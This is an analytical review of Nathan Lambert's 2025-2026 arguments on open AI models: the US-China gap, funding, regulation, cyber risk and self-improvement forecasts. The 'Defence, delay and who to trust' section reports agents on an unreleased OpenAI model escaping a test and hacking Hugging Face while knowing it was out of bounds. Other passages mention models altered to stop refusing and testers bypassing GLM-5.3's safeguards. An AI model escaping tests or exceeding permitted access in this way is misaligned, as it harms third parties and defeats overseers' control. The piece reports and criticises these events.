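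Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, fits this description fairly well. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand discussed Brand's use of it for his own programming. Brand liked its code, which he found simpler and easier to read than Codex's, OpenAI's rival tool. But when he had Codex check the work, it found unusual cases that Kimi had missed. He put Kimi at the level of GPT-5.4 or 5.5, when GPT-5.6 was already out. For simple clean-up he preferred GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, because it was fast and good enough. This is one programmer's impression, but it covers details that a benchmark average leaves out, such as how readable the code is.

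Lambert has been less successful at predicting the size of the gap. He had expected it to grow because the American closed labs have far more money and chips, but in July he admitted that it seemed to be shrinking. He and Brand suggested several reasons. Chinese labs have few paying customers, so they can use more of their chips for research. They have also obtained more chips, partly by getting around export controls. And an engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier.

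In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (April 2026), Lambert expected Chinese labs to run into funding trouble first, possibly by the end of 2026, and their models to suffer three to nine months later. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October showed little sign of this. The prediction could still come true during most of 2027, and Moonshot's demand for agreements with companies that resell K3 suggests that it wants more revenue.

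He also bet that American models would slowly regain users from early 2027. It is too early to judge that, but the supply has improved. Before October, by his count, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. American companies then released Muse Spark Open, Beam (from the start-up Reflection), Inkling 2 Small (from Thinking Machines) and, on 1 December, Amazon's Ergo. In July, Lambert had guessed that an American company would join the top group of open developers by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection. He was nearly right about the date, but the model that best fits his prediction came from Amazon, which had shut its AGI lab two days after he made the prediction.

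On the December podcast, Lambert measured the gap by finding the newest OpenAI or Anthropic model that an open model had overtaken and checking how long ago it came out. Ergo was six months behind. American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind, and Chinese ones four to six. The scores come from outside testers, but he interprets them himself. Epoch AI, using its own index, had estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average, so Lambert's figures are not unusually favorable to open models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, but that comparison is between countries and is less informative about open models.

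All of these estimates depend on the date from which the months are counted. Closed labs use their models internally before they release them. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about two weeks before it was due to publish the weights, and Lambert thought the size of K3 might add another month before other companies could adapt it. The estimates are useful for following a trend, but a company choosing a model should test it on its own work.

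### From "American DeepSeek" to Congress

Lambert launched the campaign on 4 July 2025 with *The American DeepSeek Project* (Lambert, 2025), which called for building, within two years, a fully open model that would match the frontier models of July 2025. Ten days later he wrote about Moonshot's Kimi K2, and hoped in the subtitle that America wouldn't need a third "DeepSeek moment" to wake up.

In August he turned the idea into the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. Its central request was for at least one American lab that would work only on open models and have 10,000 or more leading chips. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed, renting 10,000 chips for a year costs about $175 million, not counting staff or data. That is about thirty times the famous V3 figure, but well below Lambert's estimate of what DeepSeek spends in a year. Newer chips may cost more.

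He first looked to the government for the money. According to TBPN's summary of a July 2025 interview, he argued that public spending on computing would be cheap insurance against Chinese dominance in AI. His case rests mainly on the role of open models in research. He told Turing Post that he doesn't expect open models ever to catch up with closed ones, but thinks they will drive the next ten years of AI research. If most of that research uses Alibaba's Qwen models, Alibaba is well placed to benefit, and American researchers depend on a Chinese company continuing to publish its models.

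That is a reasonable argument for funding an American lab, though it doesn't require the lab to reach the frontier. In the ATOM data, most downloads are of small models, and a university group can't do much with a model of three trillion parameters. A cheaper programme of excellent small models, released with all their data, would meet much of the scientific need. It would do less for companies that want to run powerful agents without relying on a Chinese model.

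By September 2026 Lambert was writing for policymakers. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) lists the material he was using to prepare, from Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 defence of open models to academic work on degrees of openness. That month, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) announced that a House subcommittee had passed his Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Department of Commerce to support the use of American open models and identify what is holding them back. The act could help American models find users, but a lab with 10,000 chips would still need funding.

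### Depending on Nvidia

Nvidia has done the most to pay for American open models. It sells chips to everyone, and Lambert's explanation is that it doesn't want a few huge AI companies to take over the market and then design their own chips. It trains the Nemotron models, and in July 2026 it published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter arguing that the United States should build a strong open ecosystem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Washington that month to reassure lawmakers worried about Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models* (2026).

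When Huang resigned in November, Lambert called it a major setback in an essay. He saw open models as one of Huang's personal bets, and wrote that their funding would "very likely dry up". He also worried that nobody else as influential would defend open models if a Chinese one caused a crisis. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, nine days after the essay, and on 1 December it announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027.

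The essay's immediate worry is therefore out of date, but the dependence it describes is real. In April, Lambert had listed three reasons Nvidia might pull back even with Huang in charge. Nemotron could become good enough to compete with Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers could start making their own chips and cut into the profits that pay for Nemotron. Or Nvidia could keep its best models for itself.

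### Who would pay for a frontier model

The main objection to Lambert's hopes for open models at the frontier is that any company that spends billions on a model has a strong reason to sell access to it instead of giving it away. Lambert states this objection better than most of his critics do. He expects more companies to release small, adaptable models and fewer to release their best ones.

Money may not be enough. In his November essay, Lambert agreed with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, that the main shortage is talent. Most of the best researchers work at a few closed labs, and several companies have fallen behind the Chinese labs despite outspending them.

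Open models have also not become as cheap to use as their supporters hoped. Chips are so scarce that companies running open models can charge high margins, and Lambert concedes that if this continues, the closed labs will win on economies of scale. Their remaining advantage is ownership, since a business can train an open model on its own data and keep control of it. He admits that nobody yet knows how large the market for this is.

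Lambert proposes that a consortium of companies fund open models. He argues that as frontier models come to cost billions, companies that depend on open ones would rather each pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost than lose them. A fiftieth of $10 billion, a hypothetical cost Lambert has used, would be $200 million. In return, the companies could influence decisions such as the model's size and get access before everyone else.

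That is a lot to pay for something competitors will soon get for free. Early access would have to be worth the money, but the longer the members keep the model to themselves, the less open it is. Lambert also admits that his instinct is that the idea will fail, because training a good model takes one focused team and a consortium has to please many companies. He still calls the consortium inevitable, which is much too strong.

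Events since April suggest that individual companies are a simpler source of money than a consortium. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing, so they gain when good models are free, because customers then need somewhere to run them. Meta has its own products to support. All three therefore have a reason to release strong models on their own, though Meta's retreat after Llama 4 shows that a single company can quickly change its plans.

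## Its case on AI risk and regulation

Lambert has spent much of 2026 arguing that a general government ban on open models would do a lot of damage and prevent little harm. He doesn't claim that open models are harmless, or that the most capable models in the world should be open.

### The argument and its first test in California

Lambert starts with the benefits of open models, which limit the power of the few companies that would otherwise decide who can use AI and on what terms, and let outsiders study how models behave. In his Harvard lecture, he also argued that more openness would make AI safer.

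He accepts that releasing an open model can't be undone. If a customer misuses Claude, Anthropic can close the account, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But a ban only binds developers in the country that passes it. Labs elsewhere could keep releasing open models, and criminals would use them regardless of American law, while American companies would lose models they could use to defend themselves.

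An early version of this dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the model could cause catastrophic harm, and be able to shut it down. Supporters of open models objected that a developer can't shut down other people's copies or foresee how people will use them. Legislators partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. In July 2024 Lambert wrote that the open-source community's campaign against the bill could be a turning point for AI regulation.

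Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Lambert's post on the veto was largely about how commercial pressure weakens safety culture at the labs. He still thinks this is a serious problem.

Lambert (2026) also still uses that period to argue for calm, recalling in *Where I stand on RSI* that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when forecast. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weak reason to dismiss a later warning about much stronger models. By his own account, one harm did arrive: people use open image models to make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent.

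### The op-ed against a ban

By June 2026 the US government was much more eager to regulate AI. The president had signed an order for reviews of AI models, and the government had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced ones. Lambert and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, wrote an op-ed for general readers. Every outlet they approached rejected it, so they published it themselves.

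In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) argued mostly from the history of software. Students learn to program with open-source tools, start-ups build on them, and Linux helped to break Microsoft's hold on computing. They saw open models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that restricting open models because of China would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

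The economic argument is persuasive, but the security argument is much weaker because it treats open models like ordinary open-source software. Lambert and Xu quoted the saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but nobody can read through a model's weights and spot the dangerous parts the way programmers can read source code. The saying is not even reliable for software. PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, is open source, and in October 2026 researchers disclosed two critical flaws in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reported that one had been there for 14 years, and that someone had found it in 2024 but nobody had thought it important.

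The op-ed has only one sentence on the possibility that strong open models are a security risk. Lambert was far more candid about this in April, when writing for his own readers.

### Distillation

The closed labs complain that Chinese labs train models on the outputs of their models without permission, a practice called distillation, and so benefit from research they didn't pay for. If Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, American companies could slow them down by guarding access, and it would no longer be true that foreign developers would simply carry on after a ban.

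Lambert wrote a post on the dispute in May 2026. In an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had conceded that distillation helps open models keep up on benchmarks, though "not necessarily substantially". Outsiders can't easily check this, because the closed labs hold the records of who used their models and how much.

Distillation is also an ordinary research method. Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 partly on answers written by stronger models, so a rule broad enough to stop Moonshot could easily stop a university group too. Anthropic has already reduced the help its most advanced model gives people trying to improve other models, which Lambert and Xu called a use of monopoly power.

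Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, mentioned as a possible benefit that models trained on the outputs of well-behaved models are likely to behave fairly well themselves, because models tend to pick up the character of the model they learn from. That gives little protection against someone who deliberately trains the good behaviour out. Lambert expected attackers to be able to train their own misaligned models in three to six months or more.

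### Mythos and the cost of running it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected organizations. Many people worried that an open model would soon match it, before anyone had fixed the world's software, so some wanted to restrict open models. Lambert replied the same week that people had also called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he gave two more specific reasons for calm.

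One was the release lag. Lambert put the delay between a closed lab having an ability and an open model reproducing it at 6 to 18 months, and called this "a total blessing", because it leaves time to prepare. The other was cost. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters and that running a model of that size would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day:

$10,000 / (100 chips × 24 hours) ≈ $4.17 per chip per hour

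He told readers not to treat these estimates as fact. He argued that far fewer people can run such a model than can download it, so an open Mythos would help the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

The lag turned out to be shorter than he hoped. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, and Lambert says it crossed the same threshold. Anthropic had Mythos before announcing it, so the full lag was somewhat longer. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that the model built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and that a US government testing centre put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic has an interest in this question, but the British government's AI Security Institute had also found that the gap in cyber ability shrank during 2026, according to Anthropic co-founder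 Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

An earlier case suggests why the lag is hard to measure. Lawfare described an independent evaluation that compared Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 with closed models released about two months earlier. Kimi did well on structured security tasks but was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, so the lag depended on the task.

The cost argument is weak too. Many criminal groups and every government can afford $10,000 a day, and an attacker doesn't have to rent 100 chips, because hosting companies sell access to open models by the token. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) discusses services that sell access to models they have altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Mythos may also have been a poor basis for estimating the size of its open rivals. If GLM-5.3 is about as big as GLM-5.2, it has less than a tenth as many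 parameters as Lambert estimated.

Lambert's doubts in April hold up better than his reassurances. He said he didn't know how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos, or how much of the world's software people could repair in a few months. He admitted that releasing open models above some level of hacking ability might be "morally grey". He also suggested monitoring open models for specific abilities and regulating those if necessary, which is more useful than anything in the op-ed.

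### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert went further in *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken* on 6 October. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that attacks would have increased faster than they already were, but without a sudden jump.

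This doesn't follow from his evidence. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected organizations had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws for more than four months. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had it before any of that work was done, so a quiet September can't show what would have happened in that case. A month is also a short time, and Blanco points out that attacks can happen without anyone tracing them to a particular model. Lambert acknowledged in the post that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

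The PHP flaws and several other serious ones followed two weeks later, in a period that people soon called "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He said he largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He thought the word suited anyone already expecting a difficult few years but understated the trouble for everyone else. He drew the line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and thought the world was still on the safer side of it.

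He also looked for examples of the exaggeration he had complained about. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said Mythos in the wrong hands would be "an actual disaster", which fits the complaint. Anthropic had written only that the fallout "could be severe", and nothing that happened by October contradicts that.

Lambert considered Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long weekly reviews of AI news, one of the more reasonable people on the other side. In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Mythos would cause chaos by giving attackers so many unknown flaws to exploit. In October, he wrote that the PHP episode could have gone very badly. Amazon reported that attackers were using a flaw four days before its disclosure. 4chan stopped accepting posts, several smaller sites went offline, and staff at the Internet Archive worked through the night to bring it back. Mowshowitz compared this to the Y2K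 computer bug, which did little damage because people worked to prevent it.

The episode is good evidence against the word "fine", because avoiding something worse took so much emergency work. It is weaker evidence about open models, since researchers found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. Mowshowitz's advice was also fairly calm. He told readers to improve their security, but not to panic or cancel their travel plans.

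Epoch AI's test is more directly about open models. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to find flaws in widely used software and combine them into a working attack, which shows that an open model can do more than list possible bugs. Lambert replied that finding an exploit is only one of several steps, since an attacker still has to get the attack in front of victims. That is true, but criminals were already good at the other steps.

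According to Blanco, Lambert argued in early October that public information links most existing AI attacks to closed models, not open ones. That may be partly because misuse of open models is harder to track. A closed lab can monitor its customers and report those who misuse its models, but no developer can do this for a model running on an attacker's own machine.

At the end of October, Lambert added that the chaos Mowshowitz had predicted was so far a problem only for people running large digital products, though he accepted this could change. Lambert's prediction of an acceleration without a sudden jump may therefore still prove right. But "fine" was a poor word for a month in which so many people had to make emergency repairs, and his claim about April remains a guess.

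### Defence, delay and who to trust

The claim that defenders need open models has better support. In the summer of 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted to use closed models in its defence, but they restricted security work, so it used the open model GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan the team's own software for flaws. During the PHP emergency, the Internet Archive used Claude to repair its older software and simulated attacks with models running on its own machines.

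Closed labs could partly solve this by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions. Anthropic did so with Mythos, but only for a small group. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* called this way of restricting access excessive and probably counterproductive for security. The security specialist Joshua Saxe reached a similar view, though he worried much more than Lambert about open models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expected them to help with everything from hacking to long-running romance scams, but still wanted the debate to move beyond denying attackers access.

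Lambert's argument that a ban would only "delay the inevitable" is harder to accept, because in April he called delay a blessing. If a few extra months help people repair their software, a policy that provides that time has some value. His better argument is that an American ban wouldn't provide it, because the strongest open models in this dispute are Chinese. He has also suggested that China won't encourage open releases that spread serious risks. That looks optimistic after the release of GLM-5.3, since Anthropic's testers got past its safeguards in most attempts.

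Lambert took the Hugging Face attack as a reason to trust the closed labs less. The behaviour had developed over months, and in some cases OpenAI didn't know about a hack for weeks. He thinks the labs are too rushed to watch their models properly and that the government will act only after serious harm, and then overreact. He expects that if even one open model were used deliberately in such an attack, all the stronger open models would be severely restricted.

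He was more positive about the models, and thought they seemed generally aligned because they were trying to help one another finish a task. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, found that the agents knew the hacking was out of bounds and that this very rarely stopped them. That is hard to call good alignment, even if the instructions were poor. The labs' carelessness is also a doubtful argument for openness. OpenAI was slow to notice what its model was doing, but there may be nobody watching an open model that someone runs on their own machines.

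### Lossy self-improvement

How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. Many people at the leading labs expect recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argued that RSI requires models that can keep improving themselves, larger gains each round, and no loss of efficiency. He expects AI to become central to AI research, but he thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

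His main reason is that AI can automate only part of the research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. In post-training, he thinks over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and he doubts that agents trained on narrow goals will learn to do this soon.

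This would limit the speed-up. For example, if experiments take up 50 days of a 100-day project and AI makes them ten times faster, the project still takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant experiments would only double the speed. Lambert expects a similar limit. He accepts that designing and running experiments could soon be ten times faster, but not coming up with hypotheses or building intuition.

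He also thinks that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, and that computing power, money and company politics will hold the labs back. His historical evidence is weaker. He quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that science gets harder as it advances, supported by a fall in patents per person since the nineteenth century. Patents are a crude measure of discovery, and we can infer little from them about what thousands of AI agents can do.

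Lambert still expects the technology to improve quickly. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicted that models will be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years, because programs can measure speed and cost exactly. He thought AI could automate pretraining research on architecture and data selection in two to three years, at least for today's kind of model. But he doesn't expect this to produce models that are "dramatically different in nature", or superhuman skills with much economic value outside maths and coding.

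Lambert agreed with most of what John Schulman and two other researchers said on a podcast about current training methods, but was surprised that they expected much more from AI than he does. Schulman expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. Lambert hasn't fully decided how to respond. He says that a fundamental research breakthrough would change his mind, and that the labs may already have an unpublished one.

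The strongest challenge came a month after his October post. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slowed down. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

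Others reached similar views that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) came to expect superintelligence by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, went furthest and warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

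METR's estimate counts strongly against the view that AI barely helps with AI research, but Lambert has never held that view. A doubling is about what the 100-day project would get from very fast experiments. The disagreement is over whether the speed-up keeps growing once AI has taken over the easier half of the work. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's result can't settle this because it covers only AI research, and becoming superhuman in other fields may require data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from more computing power for experiments, which would support Lambert's point about resources.

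Lambert's view is still defensible, but it has become riskier since March. The labs have already automated a lot of the engineering, and he expects them to automate much of pretraining research too, so his forecast depends more and more on research judgement remaining hard for AI. He has offered more intuition than evidence for that assumption.
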